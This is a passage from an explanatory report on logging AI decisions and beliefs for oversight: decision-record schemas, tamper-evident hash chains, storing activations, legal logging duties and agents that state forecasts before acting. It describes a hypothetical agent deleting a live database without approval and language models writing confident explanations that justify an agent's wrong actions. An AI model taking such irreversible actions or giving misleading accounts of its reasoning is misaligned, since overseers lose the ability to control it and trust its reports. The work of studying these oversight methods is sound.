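- What is the full history of a decision, back to the first input?
- Which options and scores did the agent have at a given layer, and what reasoning did it give?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later steps?
- Where did an error start, and how far did it spread?

The graph shows which data reached a decision, but not whether they changed it. If the prompt for layer 2 included a warning, the links would be the same whether the model used it or ignored it. The second query retrieves the reasoning the model wrote in its response, which may not reflect what produced the decision.

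The evaluation is preliminary. The live connection to the sensors was unfinished, so the researchers ran their queries on an imitation of the planned printing system. They did not measure how often a query finds the true cause of an error. Their software saves only an ID and a name for each agent, so a reviewer would have to look elsewhere for the version of a tool's code.

### The Decision Event Schema

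The Decision Event Schema, or DES, takes a different approach, with one structured record for each decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, designed it for systems such as fraud detection that combine models with written rules. It has six groups of fields:

- *Decision context* covers what triggered the decision and each input, with its value, its source and the version of that source at the time.
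- *Decision logic* covers the rules the system evaluated, or the model's identity, prediction and confidence. It also includes the final output and, where available, the alternatives.
- *Decision boundary* lists decisions by other systems that fed into this one, and the systems that will use the result.
- *Decision quality indicators* include the confidence score, the completeness and age of the input data, and the level of risk.
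- *Human override record* states whether a person changed the result. If so, it gives who did it, when and why, and what the system would have done.
- *Temporal metadata* gives the time, the record's place in the sequence, and data that help to detect later changes.

Nobody may edit a record once the software has saved it. Later information goes into a new record that refers to the old one. In the loan example, the correction of 10 March would go into a new record, and the record of the refusal would still show an income of 0.

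A full record takes an estimated 5 to 20 KB, which is too much for some systems that make thousands of decisions a second, so the schema also allows a medium record of 2 to 5 KB and a minimal one of 200 to 500 bytes. The minimal record has ten required fields: the schema version, an ID, the type of decision, the type of logic, the output, whether a human overrode it, the time, the sequence number, the hash data and the level of detail. It doesn't require the inputs or the model version, so a company can comply with the schema while storing almost nothing about what its system believed.

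Solozobov suggests keeping more detail for decisions with high risk or low confidence. Low confidence is a poor trigger on its own because it misses confident mistakes, such as the database agent's at 0.978 confidence. For agents, a better trigger is an action that can't be undone, which the software can often identify from the command alone.

The schema is one researcher's proposal, and its size and speed figures are estimates. For machine-learning models, it records inputs and outputs but not how the model produced the outputs. It does not cover systems that produce open-ended text. It is still a useful checklist for an agent's record if the operator adds the context, the memory and any stated beliefs.

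### Replaying a decision and judging it

A record may let reviewers repeat a decision but not evaluate it. Solozobov notes that many logs contain the model and its inputs, so reviewers can replay the decision, but do not show whether the system had the right data, whether the model suited the purpose, or whether a human should have stepped in.

In the loan example, replaying the decision with an income of 0 produces the same refusal. This confirms that the model worked as designed, but the refusal was still a mistake. To judge the refusal, a reviewer needs to know that the income field had been blank and whether the customer had sent a payslip that nobody entered. The reviewer also needs to know whether the lender had tested its model on incomplete applications and whether its rules required a person to check them. None of this was an input to the model, so a record of inputs would leave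 it out.

A reviewer can sometimes criticise a decision that nobody can run again, for example because the provider has withdrawn the hosted model. If the record shows that an agent received a warning and still had permission to delete a database, the reviewer can criticise that permission without rerunning the decision.

The table below is a sample record for the first database agent, at the moment it deletes the database despite the recent connection. The details are invented. The rows follow the six groups of the DES, with two additions for memory and beliefs.

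| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision context | Instruction from operator 12: "free disk space". Full context as sent to the model, 10,000 tokens, nothing cut. Tool results: database "orders_test", 410 GB; one connection, an hour ago |
| Memory (added) | "18 of 20 large databases on earlier jobs were unused test copies", with links to the 20 jobs |
| Beliefs (added) | Probability of an unused test copy: 0.90 at the start, 0.978 after reading the name, 0.90 after reading the connection log |
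| Decision logic | Exact model and software versions. Rule: delete above 0.80. Option rejected: ask the operator, because the probability was above 0.80. Output: the delete command, word for word |
| Decision boundary | Instruction came directly from the operator, with no other agent in between |
| Quality indicators | Confidence 0.90. Risk high, because no backup exists. Connection log complete for the last 24 hours |
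| Human override | None. The settings did not require approval |
| Temporal metadata | 14:32:07 UTC, record 8,114, hash of record 8,113 |

Replaying the decision requires the context, including the memory note, and the versions and settings. The other entries help a reviewer judge the decision because they show that the threshold let the agent delete a database with no backup. The memory row links to the twenty earlier jobs, so the reviewer can check whether those databases were comparable to this one.

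An ordinary language-model agent would leave the beliefs row empty, since it has no stored probability to copy. The operator could ask the model to state a probability, or could store the model's activations in the hope that someone can later read the belief from them.

### The cost of storing activations

Activations take up far more space than text. Consider a model with 36 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers for every token, at 2 bytes per number:

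36 × 4,096 × 2 = 294,912 bytes, or about 295 KB per token

For a context of 10,000 tokens, this comes to about 2.9 GB. The text takes about 40 KB, so the activations are more than 70,000 times as large. An agent that makes a thousand such decisions a day would fill 2.9 TB daily. The calculation counts only each layer's final output, and storing the values computed within the layers would take more space.

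| Method | Size for a 10,000-token decision |
|---|---|
| All layers, every token | 2.9 GB |
| One layer, every token | 82 MB |
| All layers, 20 selected tokens | 5.9 MB |
| Tokens only, for later recomputation | 40 KB, plus one copy of the weights (about 16 GB) |

Storing all the activations lets reviewers use better methods for reading them that may be developed after the decision. Storing only one layer cuts the size by a factor of 36, but the operator has to choose the layer in advance, and a tool made to read a different layer won't work on the record.

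The operator can also store activations only at selected moments, such as the last few tokens before a delete command. This suits actions that the software can recognise as dangerous. It works less well if the model made its mistake earlier, for example when it first read the database's name and mistook the database for a test copy.

Storing the tokens and keeping one copy of the model's weights takes the least storage. An engineer can then recover the activations by feeding the recorded text, including the words the model wrote, back into the model. The text is already fixed, so the model makes no random choices and a single pass produces the activations for every token. A model of this size has roughly 8 billion weights, which take about 16 GB, as much space as the full activations of five or six decisions. The same copy works for every decision the model makes.

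This method fails if the rerun produces different numbers, which can happen when the hardware or software differs. An engineer can check for this by comparing the recomputed values with a small stored sample, such as one layer at 20 tokens, which takes 164 KB. For operators who have the weights, storing the tokens and a small sample is probably the best default, with fuller storage before irreversible actions.

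Customers of a hosted model usually can't save its weights or activations, because the provider returns only text. They can store the context and output themselves. A contract could also require the provider to keep the exact model version for a set time, or to store activations when the customer flags a decision.

### Cut contexts and summarised memory

A record can look complete and still be wrong about what the model received. Models can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so the software around an agent often shortens a long history. It may drop the oldest messages or cut the middle out of a long tool result, without notifying anyone. If the logging software saves the history before the cut, the record will include material the model never received. In the database example, a reviewer would find the connection log in the record and conclude that the agent had ignored it.

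The remedy is to save the context after the software makes its last cut, along with a note of what it removed and why. Some providers also shorten the text on their own servers, where the operator can't see it happen. The operator can check for this by comparing its own count of the tokens it sent with the count on the provider's bill. A lower count on the bill suggests the model did not process everything.

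Summaries cause a similar problem over longer periods. Suppose the twenty databases in the agent's memory were all on test servers, and the summary left this out. A starting probability of 0.90 was reasonable for those servers, but the current server runs a live shop. A reviewer who has only the summary can explain where the 0.90 came from but can't see why it was misleading. Each summary should link to the records it replaces, and the operator should keep those records for as long as any agent relies on the summary. If a language model wrote the summary, the operator should also record the model's prompt and response.

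### Missing links between agents

One agent often gives work to another. A person might ask a planning agent to reduce storage costs, and the planner might tell a second agent to "delete the unused test copy orders_test". The second agent then has no reason to check whether the database is disposable, because its instructions already describe it as unused. If that description is wrong, the second agent's record will still contain a clear order and a correct response. The mistake is in the planner's record, so a reviewer needs a link from one record to the other to find it.

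Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, observes that existing access-control software usually reduces a chain of delegation to one member, typically the most recent caller. The server's log would then name the second agent but not the person or the planner behind the request.

To preserve the chain, each agent can pass on an ID for the decision that led to its request, and the receiving agent can save that ID with its own record. The DES has a field for such earlier decisions, and PROV-AGENT's links serve the same purpose within one graph. Both work only if every agent in the chain takes part. If one of them belongs to another company and doesn't pass the ID on, the decisions after it can't be linked to the ones before it.

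### Records that someone can alter

The people who run a system may have reasons to change its records after an accident, and an agent with broad permissions could damage the records by mistake. The PocketOS agent might have deleted its own log along with the database if both had been stored in the same place. The simplest protection is to send records to a separate system where neither the agent nor its operators can edit or delete them.

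A *hash chain* makes changes to the records detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, called a hash, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. Each record contains the hash of the record before it, so the sample record, number 8,114, contains the hash of number 8,113. If somebody later edits 8,113, its hash will no longer match the one in 8,114.

Someone who controls the whole log can hide an edit to a record by recalculating every hash after it. They can also delete the most recent records undetected, since nothing follows them. The operator can make both changes detectable by regularly sending the latest hash and record number to an outside party, such as an auditor, who can compare them with the log later. Digital signatures also help if the person making the changes does not have the signing key.

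Recording speed is rarely a problem for language-model agents. The published figures Solozobov collects range from about 130 records a second, for a hash-chain system that also checks whether each action is permitted, to more than a million with specialised secure hardware. He estimates that full DES records might be 10 to 50 times slower, but most agents take at most a few actions a second.

None of these methods ensures that a record was accurate when it was made. A hash chain would have protected the NTSB from later changes to Uber's data, but not from an error in the summary that Uber prepared. Staff may also fill in some fields, such as the reason for an override, only as a formality. Solozobov acknowledges that the DES, like any other documentation, can decay in this way.

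### Personal data

The more a record contains, the more likely it is to include personal information. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need and gives people a limited right to have their data erased. Other laws require organisations to keep certain logs for a minimum time. Hash chains make these requirements harder to reconcile, because deleting one record breaks the chain.

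The DES recommends storing a hash instead of a personal value. In the loan example, the reviewer in June could calculate the hash of 42,000 and find that it doesn't match the record. The reviewer would then know that the model received a different income, but not which one. The reviewer could try other figures and would soon find that 0 matches. Anyone else who obtained the record could do the same, so a plain hash doesn't protect a value as easy to guess as an income very well. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents outsiders from guessing the value this way.

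If reviewers will need the actual value, the operator can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and calculate the hash chain from the encrypted version. Destroying the key makes that person's data unreadable but leaves the chain intact. A reviewer can still confirm that nobody altered the record of the refusal, but can no longer find out what income the model received.

Scoring systems can also avoid some of the problem by storing less. The lender's record needs the income the model used, but not the customer's name if an ID will do. This is harder with language-model agents, because their context may include entire emails or customer files, and nobody knows in advance which sentence will matter.

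Removing personal details from an agent's context also prevents operators from accurately recomputing the activations behind the original decision. Each token's activations depend on the text before it, so replacing a name with a placeholder changes the activations for everything that follows. Operators could keep the original activations, but someone may be able to recover the deleted text from them. Operators should therefore delete activations no later than the text they came from, and do any analysis that needs them before then.

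## What the law requires to be recorded and disclosed

Data-protection law limits what operators may store about people. Other laws require operators to keep a minimum set of records, and some give the people affected a right to an explanation. Most of these laws apply to one kind of system, such as credit scoring or automated driving. They generally cover a system's outputs, sometimes its inputs, and rarely what it believed.

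### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as assessing people's credit or screening job applicants. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records should help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its use by the *deployer*, the organisation that runs it.

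For most systems, Article 12 does not list the events to be logged, and nothing in it covers a system's intermediate state. The appliedAI Institute advises providers, the companies that develop the systems, to use their own risk assessment to decide what to log. The provider of a lender's scoring system might log only the time, the model version, the score and any error messages. A stricter provider would add the inputs, because a wrong score is hard to trace without them.

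Remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a station's cameras with a watch list, is the exception. Its logs must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The minimum log includes an image only when the system reports a match. If the system mistakes a passer-by for a wanted person, a reviewer can find the error by comparing the stored image with the watch list, even though the minimum log doesn't include the system's similarity score. The reviewer has no image to check when the system misses a wanted person.

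Article 13 requires instructions for the people who use the system. These must describe its accuracy and limitations and explain how to interpret its output and logs, but they cover the system in general, not individual decisions. Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring that overseers see a system's beliefs, since a score can be hard to interpret without knowing what the system assumed. But the article refers to available interpretation tools, so a provider with no reliable way to read its model's beliefs probably doesn't have to show them.

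Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If someone challenges a decision a year later, the log may no longer exist.

Article 86 gives people affected by most Annex III systems a right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions a human made based on the system's output, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. A deployer could comply by stating that a low score was decisive and that income was the main factor, without disclosing the income figure the system used.

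The logging duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, this amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026. For Annex III systems, including those used for credit assessment, National Law Review reports that the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For Annex I systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the logging duties, so its date needs to be checked separately.

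Technical standards may specify some of what Article 12 leaves open. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still in final draft, and that a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of the international standard. Providers do not have to follow such standards, but if the Commission formally cites one under the Act, providers who follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

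Both the Act and the standard deal with events. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, describes the standard's subject as the logging of events in AI systems. A false belief that never changes may not produce an event to log. Levine's delivery drone could have a complete log of take-off, course changes and delivery that doesn't mention the mislabelled map.

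Many systems fall outside these rules. Clearing disk space for an online shop is not an Annex III use, so Article 12 would not require a log from the agent that deleted the database. The Annex III entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Cars have their own approval rules, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly.

### Automated vehicles

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. It applies in countries that have adopted it, which do not include the United States, where the Tempe and San Francisco crashes happened. The regulation requires a *data storage system for automated driving*, or DSSAD, which has to record events such as these:

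- the driver or the system switching automated driving on or off
- a request for the driver to take over
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a manoeuvre to stop safely when the driver does not respond
- a detected collision
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle

Each entry has a date, a time to the nearest second and, where relevant, a reason. The manufacturer must also make it possible to identify the software version in use at the time.

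These entries show who was in control and what the system did. According to UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle-rules forum, the main aims of the record are to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was driving. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (2025), Chen and Hynd explain that such a record can also establish whether the manufacturer is liable for an accident.

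If Uber's car had carried only this recorder, the NTSB would have learned that the car was driving itself when it hit the woman, but would not have had the object classifications and predicted paths that showed the software's mistakes.

Newer UN rules extend to fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the forum had adopted the first global regulations for it. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) gives the new regulation's number as 185 and lists late changes to the regulation's recording rules.

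UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, which the drafters used for the recorder annex, recommends storing a continuous series of measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, around a trigger such as a collision. This improves on older crash recorders, which, as Chen and Hynd point out, typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian may leave no record. An April correction to the draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), requires camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

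Fourteen seconds of images would have covered the whole period in which Uber's software misclassified the woman. The images would have shown investigators what was on the road, but not how the software classified it. Cruise's video had the same limitation. To find a false belief, investigators would need to compare the images with the software's list of objects.

The drafters did discuss such a list. In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK submitted a proposal on "detected objects", UNECE's *DSSAD* (2026). Whether the adopted annex would expose a mistake like Uber's depends on whether it requires each object's class, position and predicted path. Recording only the class would not have been enough in Tempe, because the software's mistake about the woman's path mattered at least as much as its misclassification of her.

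The trigger also limits what the recorder can reveal, because a car that misclassifies pedestrians every day without hitting one may never set it off. This matters because, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests and more on monitoring vehicles in use and on the manufacturer's *safety case*, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe. A safety case could contain a wrong assumption about where people cross roads, as Uber's system did. Records of near misses could reveal the error before anyone was hurt, provided that near misses trigger the recorder.

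The new rules may also make investigators less dependent on manufacturers than the NTSB and Exponent were. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, so that others can retrieve the data.

### A refusal over €10 a month

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The main ruling on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency later gave CK a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

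The agency only supplied the assessment, and the operator refused the contract. But the Court had already ruled in SCHUFA (2023) that a score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, it is one when the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. The agency still gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, rejected her request to do so. She challenged this in a second court, which noticed that the score she had received suggested her credit was very good. That was hard to reconcile with a refusal over a payment of €10 a month, and the court saw clear indications that the agency's information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

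The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which data the agency used and how. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the one she had received, the agency would also have to explain the difference.

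The words "actually applied" are the most useful part of the judgment for oversight, because a company cannot comply by giving a plausible explanation if the system decided on some other basis. But CK may have no way to find out whether the system did so. An expert for the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether her own score was consistent with the others. The Court of Justice did not require the agency to give her this information.

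Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally denied access to data that would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see, so the authority's experts can check a formula even if the person never sees it.

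These rights still depend on what the company has kept. Authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, but the GDPR imposes no general duty to log automated decisions. In the earlier loan example, once the database was corrected, neither the customer nor an authority could recover the income of 0 unless the lender had kept a copy.

### Refusals of credit in the United States

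In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must state the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It may not simply state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official interpretation of Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

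The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied this duty to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not simply choose the nearest reason from a standard form if that reason is inaccurate. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check whether both circulars are still in effect before citing them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it applies even if the circulars are no longer in effect.

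Regulation B also requires consumer lenders to keep each credit application, and any other recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This is closer to a duty to preserve inputs than anything in Article 12's general wording, and the period is more than four times the AI Act's minimum. However, the rule covers only recorded information and does not require lenders to record what a model computed while evaluating the application.

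### One false estimate under each set of rules

A variation on the loan example shows how much these duties would help a reviewer. Suppose the customer's income field is blank. Before the scoring model runs, the lender's software enters an estimate of 14,000, based on her postcode and age, though her real income is 42,000. The model refuses the loan because of the low figure, and no employee looks at the estimate.

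| Information available | What it would contain | Would it reveal the false estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI Act log | Time, model version, "refused" | No |
| AI Act log with the application data | The same, plus a blank income field | No, unless the software copied the data after filling the gap |
| Article 86 explanation | The score was decisive, and income was the main factor | Not directly, though it might lead the customer to ask |
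| EU access request | The personal data used and how they affected the result | Very probably, if the lender kept the estimate |
| US refusal notice | "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" | Not directly, but the customer would have reason to object |
| Records kept under Regulation B | Recorded information used in the evaluation | Yes, if the software recorded the estimate |

A lender could therefore log every event that a reasonable reading of Article 12 requires and still leave the reviewer without the income estimate that caused the refusal. The customer's rights are more useful here, because she knows her income and would recognise the mistake at once. EU data-protection law probably entitles her to see the estimate, since the Court of Justice noted that personal data can include data a company generates itself. This right would cover the system's belief because the software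 stored it as a number about a person.

Now suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the application as text. The log contains the full application, the exact model version and the answer "refuse". The reviewer can see that the income field was blank, but not whether the model assumed a low income, treated the blank as a sign of dishonesty, or refused because of something else in the application. The lender must still give the customer a reason, so it will probably ask the model for one. A good log would preserve that reason word for word but would not show whether it was accurate.

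### How far the duties should go

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that when people and AI systems work together, even logs with inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions fall short of Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody properly exercised, and argues that ordinary logs of system events miss these causes. The argument applies well to chains of agents, where a false statement may be in another agent's instructions. But a record of every handover could still leave out what each agent believed.

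The burden of compliance is one reason to keep these duties modest. Chen and Hynd sorted possible data for vehicle recorders into "must haves" and "nice to haves", partly to limit the burden on manufacturers. Recording the inputs to a credit score would add little burden, but storing all of a language model's activations would add a great deal.

Privacy and trade secrecy are better reasons to restrict access to a record than to keep no record. Decision records could follow the Court's approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the company keeps the details and an authority or court sees them if there is a dispute. Privacy is still a reason not to store records for long, especially a language-model agent's context. Deleting them on a fixed date would reduce the privacy risk and still give reviewers time to examine them.

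The most serious objection to a duty to record beliefs is that it may not be technically feasible. A legislator can require a lender to keep its estimate of someone's income because the estimate already exists as a number. A language model may not contain such a number, in which case the operator could only record what the model wrote when asked for one. Operators might then comply by collecting confident statements that had little to do with the decision, and reviewers might trust those statements because the law required them.

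The better rule for now would probably require operators of high-risk systems to preserve the exact inputs the model received and any intermediate values the system already computes and uses. This would cover the income estimate and the predicted paths in Tempe at little extra cost. Operators of agents that can take irreversible actions should have the same duty even if Annex III does not list that use, since the database agent could destroy a company's records without being covered by any of the logging rules described here.

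## Having the system write down its beliefs before it acts

A language model does not store its beliefs as values that an operator can log, so its developers need another way to record them. Some build the agent around a separate program that keeps track of beliefs. Others train the model to state what it expects before each action, or rely on the reasoning text that most current models write anyway.

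### Programs that keep the belief for the agent

Kumar and colleagues, whose program tracks where objects might be in a text game, distinguish *simulation queries*, about what would happen after a named action, from *belief queries*, which involve no action and are only about the present. For a belief query such as "where is the egg?", the program returns the places the egg could be, ranked by probability. A reviewer could send the same query at any moment, even before the agent has proposed an action.

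In one test run, Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg that the game had placed in the garbage can. When the agent could only ask whether an action was valid, it searched the fridge, shelves and drawers until it ran out of moves. With belief queries, it received a list of the places where the game can put eggs, searched the likelier ones and then found the egg. The list was the program's prior. The researchers had taken it from the game's rules, and anyone can read it.

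Two further experiments show that the agents benefited from estimates of where unseen objects might be. In one, the program remembered what the agent had seen but gave no information about unseen objects. Agents with full beliefs consistently did better than agents with only this memory. In the other, the researchers changed the game so that objects turned up in some places much more often than in others. Some agents received the possible places with their probabilities, and others received the same places in random order with no probabilities. Both groups eventually solved about the same number of tasks, but the agents with probabilities solved them sooner.

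Making their beliefs legible didn't make these agents perform worse, though Sonnet gained little on the games it could already play well. The drawback is that somebody has to list in advance everything that might be true. If the list leaves out a place, its prior odds are zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise them, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A program built for the database agent might allow for "test copy" and "live database" but not for "test copy that the finance team has started to use". If that third possibility were true, the program would report a belief that was readable and confident but wrong.

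The belief also belongs to the program, while a separate language model chooses the action. The model may never query the program, or may ignore the answer. A reviewer who reads the program's belief therefore knows what the model could have found out, but not what it acted on.

### Active inference

*Active inference*, a framework from neuroscience, connects an agent's beliefs more closely to its actions. One mathematical model contains the agent's beliefs and goals, and the agent computes its actions from both. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) argues that this largely removes the problem of explaining the agent, because an overseer can directly inspect its beliefs and how it updates them.

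After each observation, the agent looks for the belief that minimises a quantity called *free energy*:

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E[log p(o | s)]

- s is a possible state of the world, and o is what the agent has just observed.
- p(s) is the prior, and q(s) is the new belief.
- KL measures how far the new belief has moved from the prior.
- The last term measures how well the new belief explains the observation, averaged over the states it considers possible.

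The agent has to explain what it observed without moving further from its prior than the observation justifies. If nothing restricts the form of q, the best q is the exact posterior from Bayes' rule. To choose an action, the agent applies a similar calculation to the futures it predicts.

*Active Inference* (2026) proposes active inference as a way to describe agency in AI systems. According to the paper, such an agent always uses the same decision rule, so unexpected behaviour comes from a wrong belief, an unusual preference or a wrong assumption in its model. An overseer can check each of these separately. But active inference also expresses preferences as "priors over outcomes", so a reviewer who reads that the agent gives a high prior probability to "supply meets demand" may be looking at its goal, not its belief about the power grid.

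*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) acknowledges that active inference does not specify which representations highly intelligent behaviour requires. Engineers still have to choose the states.

### When a language model explains an explicit belief

Even a readable belief can fail to reach the reviewer. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built an active-inference agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The agent's belief consists of estimates of the level, trend and volatility of demand, and its confidence in them. At each step, a language model received the old and new estimates of demand, the latest reading, a forecast and the action, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for the operator.

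The researchers then added 600 megawatts to every demand reading for ten hours, and the agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts. Three language models produced 30 explanations during this period, and none of the explanations contained any doubt about the readings. In one, GPT-4o described an increase in generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick", which matched the agent's false belief.

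In another test, the researchers picked steps where the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction, even though its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction higher. The models justified the wrong action in 80 to 95% of these cases.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers asked the model to explain why the agent chose its action, which presupposes a good reason, and told it not to focus on the maths. The false readings were only moderately larger than the agent's usual error, and the researchers did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught them. Two of the three models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are also old by now. Still, an operator could reduce the risk by displaying the agent's actual numbers next to the explanation. Detecting the false readings would also require a second source of demand data, because a belief based on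 a faulty sensor looks the same as any other.

### A forecast before every action

A language model can also write out its beliefs as part of its normal output, without a separate program. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained a coding agent to do this before every command. The agent first reasons in text and then writes a *belief state* with three parts:

- a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is broken
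- a forecast of whether the check it is about to run will pass or fail, or will give no such result, and whether the command will finish without an error
- a decision to "trust" the forecast or "abstain" from committing to it

ANTE's agent writes the command only after it has written down its forecast. "Belief" has a narrower meaning here than in a POMDP, because the agent commits to one predicted outcome with two levels of confidence. But the agent needs no list of possible states, and ordinary software can compare the forecast with the result.

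Suppose the agent is fixing a function that reads dates. Its summary might note that three other parts of the program use the function. It forecasts that changing the function's output would break them, but that all 242 tests will pass if it adds a default value instead. It adds the default value and runs the tests to check the second forecast. An agent that looked only at the one failing test might have broken the other parts without noticing.

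Training had two stages. First, the model imitated 12,500 successful attempts at programming tasks, to which the researchers had added belief states. They took the forecasts in these belief states from the recorded results, so the forecasts were written using knowledge of the outcome. Then the model worked on tasks itself, and after each check the software compared the model's forecast with the result.

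The model earned a reward α for trusting a correct forecast, paid a penalty γ for trusting a wrong one, and paid a small fixed cost κ for abstaining. Ge and colleagues chose a target accuracy q* and set the penalty to match:

γ = α × q* / (1 − q*)

If the forecast has a probability p of being right, the average reward for trusting it is αp − γ(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above q*. In a hypothetical case where the target q* is 0.80 and the reward α is 1, the penalty γ is 4. If abstaining also carries a penalty of 0.5, the model does better by trusting whenever p is above 0.70, because any expected loss from trusting is then smaller than 0.5. A reviewer who reads "trust" in such a system therefore should not assume that the agent was at least 80% sure.

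The largest version solved 57.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. A matched agent trained without belief states solved 51.0%, and one that kept a written memory of past steps solved 52.4%. After the first stage of training alone, the agent with belief states led the matched agent by only 0.6 percentage points, so writing beliefs down did little until the model also learned from whether they were right.

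Over the second stage, the share of correct forecasts on checks with a clear result rose from 44% to 69%. That is accurate enough to help a programmer's agent choose between edits, but almost a third were still wrong, so a reviewer shouldn't approve an irreversible command because of a single forecast.

The training also treated the parts of the belief state differently. The software trained the forecast only on what happened, so the model gained nothing directly by predicting success to make its work look better. The summary received no training signal in the second stage because, as Ge and colleagues put it, "nothing checks a summary". This is unfortunate for oversight, since the summary is where the agent would write that a database is an unused test copy.

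Ge and colleagues also use the forecasts to choose actions. When the agent abstains or predicts a failure, the software has it write three alternative steps and runs the one with the best forecast. This raised the largest version's score slightly, to 57.8%. Choosing steps this way also favours those the model is too optimistic about, so operators who use this method should measure the accuracy of the selected forecasts separately.

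### What a correct forecast establishes

Reviewers can check an agent's forecasts against outcomes to see whether it is *calibrated*, meaning that its claims come true as often as its stated confidence implies. If an agent gives 200 forecasts a probability of 0.95 and only 160 come true, it is overconfident, and the reviewer can treat its next 0.95 as closer to 0.80. This doesn't require access to the model's internals. However, it works only for groups of similar forecasts, and a record from test servers may be of little use in judging forecasts about live ones.

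High confidence takes many cases to verify. To be 95% sure that an agent's error rate is below 2%, as it claims, a reviewer would need about 150 independent cases without an error. A busy coding agent can produce that many test results in a day, but it would be too risky to collect 150 cases of deleting databases that might be live.

A forecast can also come true when the belief behind it is false. If the database agent used ANTE's format, it might write "orders_test is an unused test copy", predict that the delete command will finish without an error, and choose "trust". If orders_test were actually a live database, the command would still finish without an error, and the agent would get credit for a correct forecast even though it had deleted the company's orders.

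The operator can do better by requiring a forecast whose result depends on the belief:

| Forecast before the deletion | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| The delete command will finish without an error | Nothing about whether the database is in use |
| The connection log will show no connections in the last 30 days | A good deal, since a live database would probably have some |
| Nobody will report missing data within a week | A good deal, but only after the damage |
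| Nobody will ever need this data | Nothing conclusive, however long the operator waits |

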